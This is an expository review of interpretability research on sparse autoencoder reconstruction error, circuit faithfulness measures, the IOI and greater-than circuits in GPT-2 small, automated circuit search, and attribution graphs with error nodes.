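Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector directly. They used Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, which are larger than GPT-2, because these models have large public collections of SAEs. They collected about 247,000 activations from 300 passages, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. They fitted linear predictions on 150,000 activations, tested them on the rest, and scored them by $R^2$, the share of the variance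 that a prediction accounts for.

First they tried to predict the size of the error by looking for a single direction $a$ such that $a \cdot h$ approximates $\|e\|^2$, the error's squared length. They report that this accounted for between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's size, although the score was lower in the first few layers and fell steeply in the last few. One can therefore mostly predict from the activation, before running the SAE, which tokens it will reconstruct badly. On the 9-billion-parameter model, simpler predictors such as the identity of the token, the number of active latents or the model's loss did much worse, except in the first few layers, where token identity worked better.

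A linear formula can predict a squared length if the vector is a sum of separate features. Suppose $v = \sum_i w_i y_i$, where the directions $y_i$ are perpendicular and of length one, and each $w_i$ is either 0 or a fixed value $s_i$. Then

$$\|v\|^2 = \sum_i w_i^2 = \sum_i s_i w_i = a \cdot v \quad\text{with}\quad a = \sum_i s_i y_i .$$

The middle step works because $w_i^2 = s_i w_i$ whether $w_i$ is 0 or $s_i$. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction is only approximate, but an error made largely of features the SAE failed to learn should still give a high score.

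Engels and colleagues then tried to predict the error vector itself with a linear map $B$, so that $Bh \approx e$. The score ranged from 15% to 72%, and was lower for SAEs with more latents or a higher L0. The map does more than correct for reconstructions that are too short. If it did only that, $Bh$ would point in almost the same direction as $h$, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

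This splits the error into a linear part, $Bh$, and a nonlinear part, $e - Bh$. Two simple cases show what the parts could mean. If an SAE has no latent for some unit direction $d$, its error along $d$ is the activation's whole component in that direction, $(h \cdot d)\,d$, which is linear in $h$. If the SAE has a latent for $d$ that activates only when the feature is strong, the error is large for weak values and zero for strong ones, a pattern that no linear map reproduces exactly.

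The size of the nonlinear part, as a share of the variance of the activations, is roughly

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} \approx \mathrm{FVU} \times (1 - R^2).$$

Suppose a small SAE leaves 25% of the variance unexplained and a linear map predicts 60% of that error. The nonlinear part is then 10% of the variance. If a larger SAE leaves 15% unexplained and a linear map predicts a third of that, the nonlinear part is still 10%, so all of the improvement came from the linear part.

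Engels and colleagues found this pattern in the middle layers of both Gemma models, at layer 12 of the smaller and layer 20 of the larger. At a fixed L0, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size, both on average and on individual tokens, while the number of latents grew more than tenfold. Increasing the number of active latents did reduce the nonlinear part.

In the other layers tested, the nonlinear part shrank somewhat as dictionaries grew, but those layers have fewer public SAEs, so the trend is uncertain. The claim that part of the error stays constant however large the dictionary is therefore rests on two layers and an extrapolation from the available sizes. Under the same extrapolation, the total error levels off above the nonlinear part, so some linearly predictable error would also remain in very large SAEs.

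Larger SAEs also fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. For each pair of SAEs at layer 20 of the larger model, Engels and colleagues predicted the larger SAE's error on each token by multiplying the smaller SAE's error by a constant. The predictions were good, but got worse as the two SAEs differed more in size. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a passage are harder to reconstruct, and guessed that the activations at those tokens hold more features.

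### Testing the linear and nonlinear parts

To test whether the two parts differ, Engels and colleagues repeated the size test on each, using 329 SAEs. The linear map $a \cdot h$ predicted the squared length of the activation almost perfectly, that of the linear error well, and that of the nonlinear error notably less well. This suggests that features the SAE has yet to learn make up a smaller share of the nonlinear error than of the linear error.

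They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error, the linear and the nonlinear. The error came from an SAE with about 16,000 latents for the larger Gemma model, and was split about equally between the two parts. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained in the linear part and 59% in the nonlinear part. To compare how interpretable the latents were, they had a language model write an explanation of each latent from examples, then predict from that explanation alone where the latent would activate. The latents from the linear part scored about five percentage points higher.

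Both differences are in the expected direction but small. An SAE can reconstruct about 41% of the variance of the nonlinear part, and the SAE's latents are only slightly harder to explain, so this part is far from pure noise. If it contained only distortion from the original SAE, one might expect larger differences.

The nonlinear part also affects the model's predictions, so an explanation that treated it as irrelevant noise would be incomplete. When Engels and colleagues ran the larger Gemma model on the SAE's reconstruction plus one of the two parts, either part removed about as much of the increase in loss as its size would suggest, with perhaps a little extra benefit from the linear part.

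Interpreting the linear and nonlinear errors requires an assumption about activations. Engels and colleagues treat an activation as a sum of sparse features plus a dense remainder that no short list of latents can represent. On this view, the linear error is mostly missing features and the dense remainder, and the nonlinear error is mostly distortion that the SAE introduces. They tested this by feeding an SAE its own reconstructions, which are made of known latents. They hid some of the latents to imitate missing features, and added random noise either to the input, to imitate the dense remainder, or to the output, to imitate distortion. Their estimates correlated with the two kinds of noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But when they used sums of random vectors instead of real reconstructions, the method gave wrong answers even without noise.

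The split is thus only as trustworthy as the resemblance between real activations and sums of SAE latents, which researchers have tested on GPT-2 small. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in an interim research report on activation plateaus, found that real activations have a margin within which changes barely affect the model's output. In their example, this margin extended to about 40 degrees when they rotated a real activation in a random direction, while artificial activations had no such margin. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations Composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, then built activations out of SAE latents. These resembled real activations on one test of the model's sensitivity, provided that their sparsity and the angles between their latents matched those of real activations. But they had no comparable margin, so a plausible combination of latents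 lacks something that real activations have.

### Attempts to reduce the nonlinear part

Engels and colleagues tested whether the nonlinear error arises because the SAE's encoder picks the wrong latents or the wrong values for them. They kept the dictionaries of the SAEs at layer 20 of the larger Gemma model and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a search that adds latents one at a time and readjusts their values. The search used the same number of active latents per token as the original SAE. The total error fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed.

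The Gemma result resembles Choi and colleagues' result on artificial data with 12,288 directions, where the dictionaries were poor and searching for a better set of latents barely helped. It suggests that a fixed dictionary limits how far the error can fall more than the choice of latents does.

The error at one layer might also come from computation in earlier layers. In Gemma 2, the residual stream after layer 20 is the sum of the stream before it and what the layer's attention and MLP add. Engels and colleagues used a linear map to predict the layer-20 error from the SAE reconstruction of each of these components. Individual components accounted for 4% to 14% of the nonlinear part of the error and 6% to 10% of the total error. The layer-20 reconstruction accounted for 50% of the nonlinear part, but this is partly true by definition, because the nonlinear part is $h - \hat h - Bh$, which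 includes the reconstruction $\hat h$.

The predictions from earlier components help anyone tracing a computation through several layers, who would otherwise have to treat the whole error as unexplained. But the predictions from any one component still leave at least 86% of the nonlinear part unexplained.

### Other data and other models

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on medical questions and answers alone, about 50 million tokens. These SAEs explained 15 to 20% more of the variance than the general-purpose Gemma SAEs, and a linear map predicted a smaller share of their error. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that much of the linear error in general-purpose SAEs consists of features that the dictionary had no room for, and that a narrower subject frees up room.

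O'Neill and colleagues report that their SAEs had a smaller total error than the general-purpose ones but a higher nonlinear FVU. If both findings hold, the whole improvement came from the linear part, as it did when Engels and colleagues increased the dictionary size. The two studies used the same method on the same family of models, so comparing them checks whether the pattern holds under different training data, but not whether it extends to GPT-2 or Pythia.

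Engels and colleagues did not test GPT-2 or Pythia. The experiment would take little compute on GPT-2 small, because public SAEs exist for every layer and the map would have only 768 by 768 entries. Leaving out early tokens, as they did, would also avoid most of the problems caused by massive activations.

Gao and colleagues found one likely source of error by inspecting GPT-2 small's SAEs at layer 8. The two most frequently active latents were always the same pair. One became more active as a passage went on and was active on about 40% of tokens, while the other became less active and was active on about 35%. Both looked as though they should have been active more often, and Gao and colleagues suspected that the limit of $k$ active latents cut off their lower values. Every token has a position in the text, so a method that describes each token with a few latents is poorly suited to representing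 position. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a small separate channel for dense information of this kind.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs trained on Pythia models of many sizes with SAEs trained on transformers of the same design with random weights. In many settings the two had similar reconstruction errors, and their latents received similar scores from automatic explanation methods. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing about language, so a low reconstruction error on a trained Pythia model is weak evidence that an SAE has captured what the model learned. The size of the error is also weak evidence of how much computation remains unexplained, because some of the error could come from the general shape of transformer activations.

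## How much of a task a discovered circuit accounts for

Putting an SAE's reconstruction back into a model tests how much of one layer the SAE captures, on any input text. A circuit explains a single task and can span all the layers. The circuits in this section are made of whole attention heads and whole MLP layers, though researchers also build circuits from SAE latents and transcoders.

### Faithfulness and the choice of ablation

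Every circuit test needs a measure of how well the model does the task. For indirect object identification (IOI), the usual measure is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong name. A logit difference of $d$ means the right name is $e^d$ times as likely as the wrong one, so the two are equally likely at 0 and the right name is about 20 times as likely at 3.

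To test a circuit $C$, researchers run the model $G$ on the task prompts three times. They record the average score $m(G)$ with the model intact, $m(C)$ with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ with everything ablated. Then

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model's performance and 0 if it does no better than the fully ablated model. The score can exceed 1 because some components reduce performance on the task, and a circuit that omits them may outperform the full model.

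The share of a task attributed to a circuit depends on what replaces the ablated outputs. Zeros are the simplest choice, but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) repeats a common warning that they may lie outside the range of normal activations and so break the model even when the ablated component is unimportant. A mean over similar prompts keeps what those prompts share and removes what varies. Resampling uses the component's activation on one other prompt, such as the same sentence with a different name.

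Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that small changes to the ablation method or the score greatly change the measured faithfulness. They argue that in many cases no method is correct, because the ablation determines which task the circuit has to do. With zero ablation, an IOI circuit must include whatever leads the model to produce a name at all. With mean ablation over similar sentences, the ablated components still carry the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the right one. Two researchers using different ablations could therefore report different circuits for nominally the same task and both be right.

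### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues found the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects to make prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Over 100,000 prompts, the model scored the indirect object ("Mary") above the subject ("John") 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, or typical odds of about 35 to 1. The logit difference compares only the two names, and the model gave the right name a mean probability of 49%, so about half the probability went to other tokens.

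They worked backwards from the output using path patching. This takes one head's output from a run on a different prompt, here one with three unrelated names, and feeds it into the original run along only a chosen path. If the path leads straight from the head to the final scores, the drop in logit difference measures the head's direct effect on the answer. After finding the heads that produce the answer, they looked for the heads that feed those, and so on back towards the input.

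For the example sentence, the resulting account runs as follows:

1. At "went", previous token heads copy in information about the token before it, "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and induction heads attend to "went". Both kinds add a signal for where the first "John" was.
3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pass on a signal that turns later heads away from that name (the S is for "subject").
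4. Also at "to", name mover heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and raise its score.

The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Three are name movers, four are S-inhibition heads, and nine do the earlier steps. Two more, the negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these protect the model from large losses when it is wrong.

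The last eight heads are backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues found by accident. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy, but they did not test this.

The evidence for the individual roles varies in strength. To test whether name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. For name movers, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They also separated two signals in the S-inhibition heads' output, the repeated name itself and its earlier position, and found that position matters more. For the duplicate token and induction heads, they say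 they skipped some checks on the weights for lack of time.

### What 87% leaves out

When everything outside the circuit was set to its mean over sentences with three unrelated names, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. That leaves about 3.10, or 87%, and typical odds of about 22 to 1 instead of 35 to 1.

The choice of reference sentences affects the score. Wang and colleagues avoided averaging over the IOI prompts because every IOI prompt repeats a name. The average would have preserved that information, and the ablated heads would still have contributed to the task. Their 87% is also a plain ratio with no baseline subtracted. Subtracting one would make little difference if the fully ablated model's logit difference between the names were near zero, but if it were 2, the same circuit would score 71% on the formula above.

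A smaller circuit does about as well as the 26-head one. Wang and colleagues built a naive version with only the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, and two heads of each earlier kind, 13 in all, and it came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. Faithfulness alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the 26-head circuit, even though the model contains the backup heads and uses them when others fail.

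Wang and colleagues added a completeness test to catch this. If a circuit $C$ contains everything the model $M$ uses for the task, then removing the same heads $K$ from both should affect both equally, so

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every $K$ inside the circuit, where $F$ is the average logit difference. Suppose a model has two identical pathways for a task and either one is enough. A circuit with one pathway is perfectly faithful. Remove that pathway from both, however, and the circuit fails while the model carries on.

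There are too many subsets to test them all. When Wang and colleagues chose $K$ at random or removed one whole class of heads, the gap was small for their circuit and large for the naive one. When they searched for the worst $K$ by adding heads one at a time to widen the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference (the faithfulness figure is also 87%, by coincidence). The naive circuit's worst gaps were about as large. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them.

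The minimality test checks whether the circuit includes heads that do nothing. For each head, the test searches for a set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter. With those other heads removed, every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, so none was irrelevant, though some contributed very little.

The largest omission is the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues left all 12 of them running normally, along with the layer normalisation and the embeddings. The 87% is therefore the result for 26 heads plus 36,864 MLP neurons that the explanation doesn't cover. Removing any single MLP layer except the first had little effect on the task, but removing all the later ones left the model unable to do it. The later layers therefore contribute something essential, which several of them can apparently supply.

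Wang and colleagues list several things they do not understand, including the MLPs, layer normalisation and the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads. They found that these heads attend to the second "John", but not why. They also did not investigate how the induction heads, which normally help to copy a repeated sequence, come to signal a position in this task.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found such prompts without a circuit. On the altered prompts, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary",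 which the circuit does not explain.

### The greater-than circuit

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) found a circuit centred on MLP layers in the same model. Their prompts look like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 32 makes sense. They scored the model by the total probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%.

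The circuit has seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11, counting from 0. The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence. MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the scores of later years, and MLP 11 mainly raises the scores of the 50 or so years after the start year, which fits the usual length of wars and dynasties.

To test the circuit, Hanna, Liu and Variengien replaced all inputs outside its paths with activations from sentences whose start year ended in 01. The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the original. When only the circuit received the 01 activations, the score fell to −36.6%. Using −36.6% as the fully ablated baseline would give a normalised faithfulness of 92%, so the choice of baseline alone moves the result by about three points.

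The greater-than result is stronger evidence than the IOI result in one respect, because the early MLP layers also ran on the wrong year. But the circuit treats each MLP layer, with its 3,072 neurons, as one component. Identifying which layers do the comparison only begins to explain how they do it, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien went on to study separately.

### Automated search

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, meaning connections from one component's output to a later component's input, and ablating them one at a time is slow. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. If $z_u$ is the output of component $u$ on the original prompt and $z'_u$ its output on a corrupted prompt, the estimated effect on the loss $L$ of corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

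$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L .$$

The estimate fails when the loss is flat near the original activation but changes further away. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov therefore average the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted prompt's embeddings $x'$ and the original's $x$:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right).$$

Five integration steps were enough for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It was compared with plain edge attribution patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The goal was to find circuits with 1–2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

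EAP-IG matched or beat plain EAP on all six tasks. The gap in faithfulness was about 0.1 on greater-than and at least 0.2 on naming the country for a given capital. On subject–verb agreement, plain EAP's circuits were entirely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because it underestimated the importance of the connection from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer.

IOI was the exception. Circuits found by both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when the search used the logit difference, while circuits found by ablating each edge directly soon passed 0.8.

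Most automatic methods also ignore token position, so they include an edge at every position or leave it out entirely. The IOI circuit is specific to positions, and its 26 heads, counted only at the positions where they act, make up 1.1% of the possible pairs of a head and a token position. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, found that adding up an edge's scores across positions lets positive and negative effects cancel. For IOI in GPT-2 small, this changed 17% of the edges ranked in the top 1%, compared with 4% when only the sample of prompts changed. On the greater-than task, their position-aware circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

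### Other prompts for the same task

A circuit's score applies to the prompts used to test it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits transfer between variants of the same task. Their IOI variants differed in whether the prompts had two or three people, active or passive sentences, and names or single letters. For each variant, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit, keeping the top 5% of edges, then ran that circuit on the other variants. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse on another variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise.

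| Task | Model | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Sequence completion | GPT-2 small | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All four tasks | All three models | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The full set also includes addition and matching objects to boxes, and two larger models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Transfer in one direction is ambiguous, since one variant's mechanism may contain the other's or the two may only overlap. The seven pairs with no transfer are better evidence that the model handles variants of one task differently. For IOI in GPT-2 small, part of the failure could come from the search method, EAP-IG, because it did poorly on that task in the earlier comparison. The test can be passed, since transfer was perfect for sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated sequence.

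Rai, Geva and Yao also ran the search on an equal mix of two unrelated tasks. In Llama, a circuit found on addition alone had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on matching objects to boxes. A circuit found on the mix scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on matching, and nearly all its edges came from the two single-task circuits. They saw the same pattern in GPT-2 small. High faithfulness does not show that a circuit is one mechanism, because a search will combine several if the prompts require them.

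A circuit usually performs much worse on tasks other than the one it was found on. When Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov ran each task's circuit on the other tasks, most pairs scored near zero, except closely related ones such as the versions of greater-than. The 87% for IOI is therefore a share of one score on 15 templates and cannot be read as the share of GPT-2 small that the circuit explains.

Other tasks involve more of the model. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for the circuit that determines whether a sentence such as "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a living thing. In three of the four models, including GPT-2 small, the circuit needed 7–13% of the model's edges to reach a faithfulness of 0.85, and the circuits transferred only partly to related tests. GPT-2 small made the intended distinction on about half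 of the prompt pairs, and the search used only pairs it got right.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

If faithfulness is imperfect but still ranks circuits correctly, researchers can use it to choose between them. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on published circuits for four tasks in pretrained models, including IOI and greater-than, and on ten artificial tasks with known mechanisms. They compared circuits of equal size using two measures. Faithfulness was how closely the circuit's output distribution matched the full model's, by KL divergence. Behaviour was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 new prompts, with activations from three other prompts in turn replacing the excluded connections. (For greater-than, they counted valid years instead.)

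The published IOI circuit agreed with the full model on 99.00% of answers. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' 87%, because agreement only requires the right name to rank first, by any margin. Even the gradient-based circuits with a faithfulness of 0.6 would have a logit difference of roughly 2.1, which still makes "Mary" about eight times as likely as "John". In Geng and colleagues' tests, EAP-IG circuits for IOI agreed with the model on 98% of answers. But the published circuit for completing Python documentation strings agreed on only 34%.

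The circuit with the better faithfulness score in a pair often had the worse behaviour. When both measures used resampling, this happened in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of circuits that four automatic methods produced for the four pretrained-model tasks. The rate depended on the method and was highest for EAP-IG. Scoring circuits by logit difference or by probability difference did not solve the problem.

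Many of these reversals are small. Choosing by faithfulness lowered agreement by between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points on average. With 100 prompts and three replacements each, one answer changes agreement by a third of a point, so some pairs differ by only a handful of answers. Both measures come from runs with the rest of the model disrupted, and neither measures the mechanism directly. Some disagreement between them is expected, because KL divergence compares the whole distribution and agreement compares only the top answer.

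The problem is more serious with other ablations. Geng and colleagues made variants of the published circuits by replacing some of their connections with excluded ones. With mean ablation, ranking by faithfulness put a worse variant above the published IOI circuit in 33.9% of comparisons, with an average loss of 6.6 points. With zero ablation, it misranked 53.4% of pairs of greater-than variants, which is no better than chance, with an average loss of about 26 points.

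Geng and colleagues think faithfulness can misrank circuits because ablating everything around a circuit alters its inputs. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had ranked wrongly on two separate sets of prompts, and restored the normal activations of some excluded connections. In 96 pairs, restoring some set of connections reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, they needed to restore only about 5% of the groups of connections they had defined, typically 17 connections. They tried up to 50 random sets of connections per pair, which made success more likely. Still, components that researchers leave out of a circuit can evidently supply conditions that the circuit needs.

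### Brackets and prompts the model gets wrong

Nearly all circuit searches use prompts that the model answers correctly. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how models close the brackets in a line of Python such as "print(str(str(454", a task that models start to fail as it gets harder. Each model has one token for each number of closing brackets from one to four. They checked whether each attention head's direct contribution to the output favoured the right token over the other three. The table shows how many heads did so on at least 70% of prompts.

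| Closing brackets needed | GPT-2 small accuracy | Reliable heads in GPT-2 small | Pythia-6.9B accuracy | Reliable heads in Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 100% | 18 |
| 2 | 100% | 5 | 100% | 7 |
| 3 | 49% | 2 | 100% | 4 |
| 4 | 0% | 1 | 83% | 2 |

Only one head in GPT-2 small was reliable for more than one row, and none was reliable for three or four. Rai, Moran and colleagues conclude that the models have no single bracket-counting mechanism. Many heads and neurons each raise the scores of several bracket tokens, and the model's answer is the token with the highest total score, so a short list of heads describes the computation badly.

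They also searched for circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.9 by ablating attention heads and leaving all MLP layers in place. Faster gradient-based searches had not given reasonable faithfulness. The search starts from correct answers, so it could not be run on four brackets in GPT-2 small, because the model got none of those right.

Strengthening the most reliable heads fixed most of the errors. With 60 heads strengthened, all seven models in the study reached about 100% accuracy at every level, except GPT-2 small with four brackets. In Pythia-6.9B, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads was enough, so the model has redundant heads for this task, much as GPT-2 small does for IOI.

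The exception, GPT-2 small on four brackets, remains unexplained. Like GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium has a single reliable head for this task and starts from 0%, yet strengthening ten heads brings it to about 100%. Rai, Moran and colleagues compared the number and noisiness of the two models' heads, found little difference, and attributed GPT-2 small's failure to a factor they did not identify.

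## Circuits of learned features and their error nodes

A circuit made of whole attention heads and MLP layers, such as the greater-than circuit, leaves the inside of each part unexplained. Researchers can work at a finer scale by building circuits from latents, but latents never add up to the whole activation. If $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is the direction it adds, then

$$h = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + e,$$

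where $b$ is a constant and $e$ is the reconstruction error. A graph made only of latents would describe a model that runs on reconstructions, which predicts text worse than the original and may do the task in another way. Researchers therefore add an error node to hold $e$ wherever a dictionary replaces an activation. With every error node included, the graph reproduces the model's output exactly. An error node has no description, since it is the sum of whatever the dictionary missed, so the share of a computation that passes through error nodes is a measure of its residue.

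### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues (2025) built graphs of this kind for Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They used separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at each layer. For subject–verb agreement, the method works as follows:

1. Take two prompts that need different verbs, such as "The teacher" (has) and "The teachers" (have), and score the model by the difference between the logits of the two verbs.
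2. Run the model on both prompts and record every latent and every error.
3. For each node, estimate how much the score on the first prompt would change if the node took its value from the second.
4. Estimate how strongly the nodes affect one another, and keep the nodes and edges above a threshold.

Running the model once per node would take too long, so step 3 uses the same gradient shortcut as edge attribution patching. A latent's value is a single number, but an error is a vector, so one error node can combine the effects of many missing features. Researchers cannot tell how many from the size of the node's effect.

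Faithfulness was measured by replacing every node outside the circuit with its average over the dataset. The result depends heavily on the error nodes, especially those in the residual stream. Removing them did far more damage than removing the errors in the attention and MLP outputs. One reason is that an MLP error covers only what the SAE missed in one layer's output, and the rest of the stream bypasses that layer. A residual-stream error covers everything the SAE missed in the combined output of all the layers so far, and later layers can't get that information from anywhere else.

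### What the residual-stream errors do in Gemma 2 2B

In 2025 a team studied one of these circuits to find out what the residual-stream errors contribute. The task was subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. After "The girls that the assistants hate", Gemma 2 2B should choose a verb that agrees with "girls", such as "go".

The team first found that prompts on which the model is unsure of the answer can distort the average faithfulness score. On these prompts, the intact and fully ablated models score almost the same, so the denominator of the faithfulness ratio is close to zero and the ratio can take extreme values. The team kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model clearly preferred the right verb. The faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes then fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half the prompts and failed almost completely on the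 other half. The team used a gradient estimate that needs less compute than the one Marks and colleagues used, so the 0.53 does not correct their published results.

The team hypothesized that the errors hold unfinished stages of a feature that the SAEs capture only later. A latent for "plural subject" becomes important at layer 18, after a long run of important error nodes. In the restoration test, they first replaced the last token's residual-stream errors with their averages at every layer except the last two, which cut faithfulness to 0.13. Then they set chosen latents back to their values in the intact model.

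Restoring the plural-subject latent was not enough, but restoring about 25 latents at layers 18 and 19 brought faithfulness back to roughly 0.75–0.85. Much of the errors' effect on the answer therefore passes through latents that the SAEs capture. The errors are not necessarily early versions of those latents, however. They could hold separate features that feed into the same latents, and restoring latents that strongly favour the right verb would improve the score wherever their inputs came from.

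A reader of the study raised another objection, based on the split Engels and colleagues made between linear and nonlinear error. If only the nonlinear part matters here, the errors may contain no information about the sentence and may only keep the activations in the range that later layers normally receive. But when the team inserted the errors from a prompt that needed the other verb form, the model shifted towards that form, so the errors must hold some information about the subject. They may also keep the activations in range, and the team had not tested the linear and nonlinear parts separately.

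### Building an attribution graph for one prompt

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built graphs from transcoders instead of SAEs. They trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, about 88 of them active per token, and left about 11.5% of the MLP outputs unreconstructed. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, about 235 of them active per token, and left 21.7% unreconstructed.

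The simplest test is to put the transcoder in place of every MLP layer and run the model. Ameisen and colleagues did this on prompts that the 18-layer model had got right with less than 80% confidence. The most likely next token stayed the same in only 50% of cases, partly because errors at one layer disturb the inputs of the next. For a graph that describes the original model, they therefore made further changes for each prompt:

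1. Run the original model and record, at each layer and token, the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction.
2. Add these differences back as constants. They become the error nodes.
3. Freeze the attention patterns (the weights each head gives to earlier tokens) at the values they had in that run. Freeze the divisors in layer normalisation too.

The result has exactly the same activations and output as the original model on that prompt. Every remaining step is linear except the threshold that each latent must pass to become active, so one can write the input to a latent as a sum. If latent $s$ has the value $a_s$, the edge from $s$ to a later node $t$ is

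$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The input to $t$, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges. The other nodes are the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the possible next tokens.

For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In its graph, latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed latents that promote words starting with the matching letters, and these feed latents that promote "DAG".

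To find which nodes matter, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale so that the edges into each node sum to one. Call the resulting matrix $\hat A$, with a row for each node and a column for each of its possible inputs. Its square gives the strength of two-step paths, its cube that of three-step paths, and so on, so the total influence along paths of every length is

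$$B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots = (I-\hat A)^{-1} - I .$$

They then remove nodes and edges with little influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold.

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one ends there, which can block an explanation entirely. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled letters, it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace which features in the request had led to the refusal.

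### The replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of the influence in a graph comes from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that reaches it from the prompt's tokens along paths containing only latents. If $t$ is the output token and $E$ is the set of nodes for the prompt's tokens,

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{u\in E} B_{t,u}.$$

The completeness score examines each node separately. Let $f_v$ be the share of node $v$'s input that comes from anything other than error nodes. Completeness is the average of $f_v$, weighted by each node's influence on the output:

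$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}},$$

where the output node itself counts with a weight of one.

Suppose the output gets 90% of its input from one latent, that latent gets 90% from a second, and the second gets 90% from a word in the prompt, with error nodes supplying the rest at each step. Every node is 90% explained, so completeness is 0.90. The replacement score is $0.9^3$, or 0.73. With ten steps instead of three, completeness would still be 0.90 but the replacement score would be 0.35.

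The same reasoning gives an exact relation for any graph. Start at the output and step backwards at random, choosing each input with a probability equal to its share, until reaching a token of the prompt or an error node. The replacement score $R$ is the probability of ending at a token. One minus the completeness score $C$ is the average probability, at each step, of landing on an error node. If the walk takes $N$ steps on average, then

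$$1 - R = N\,(1 - C).$$

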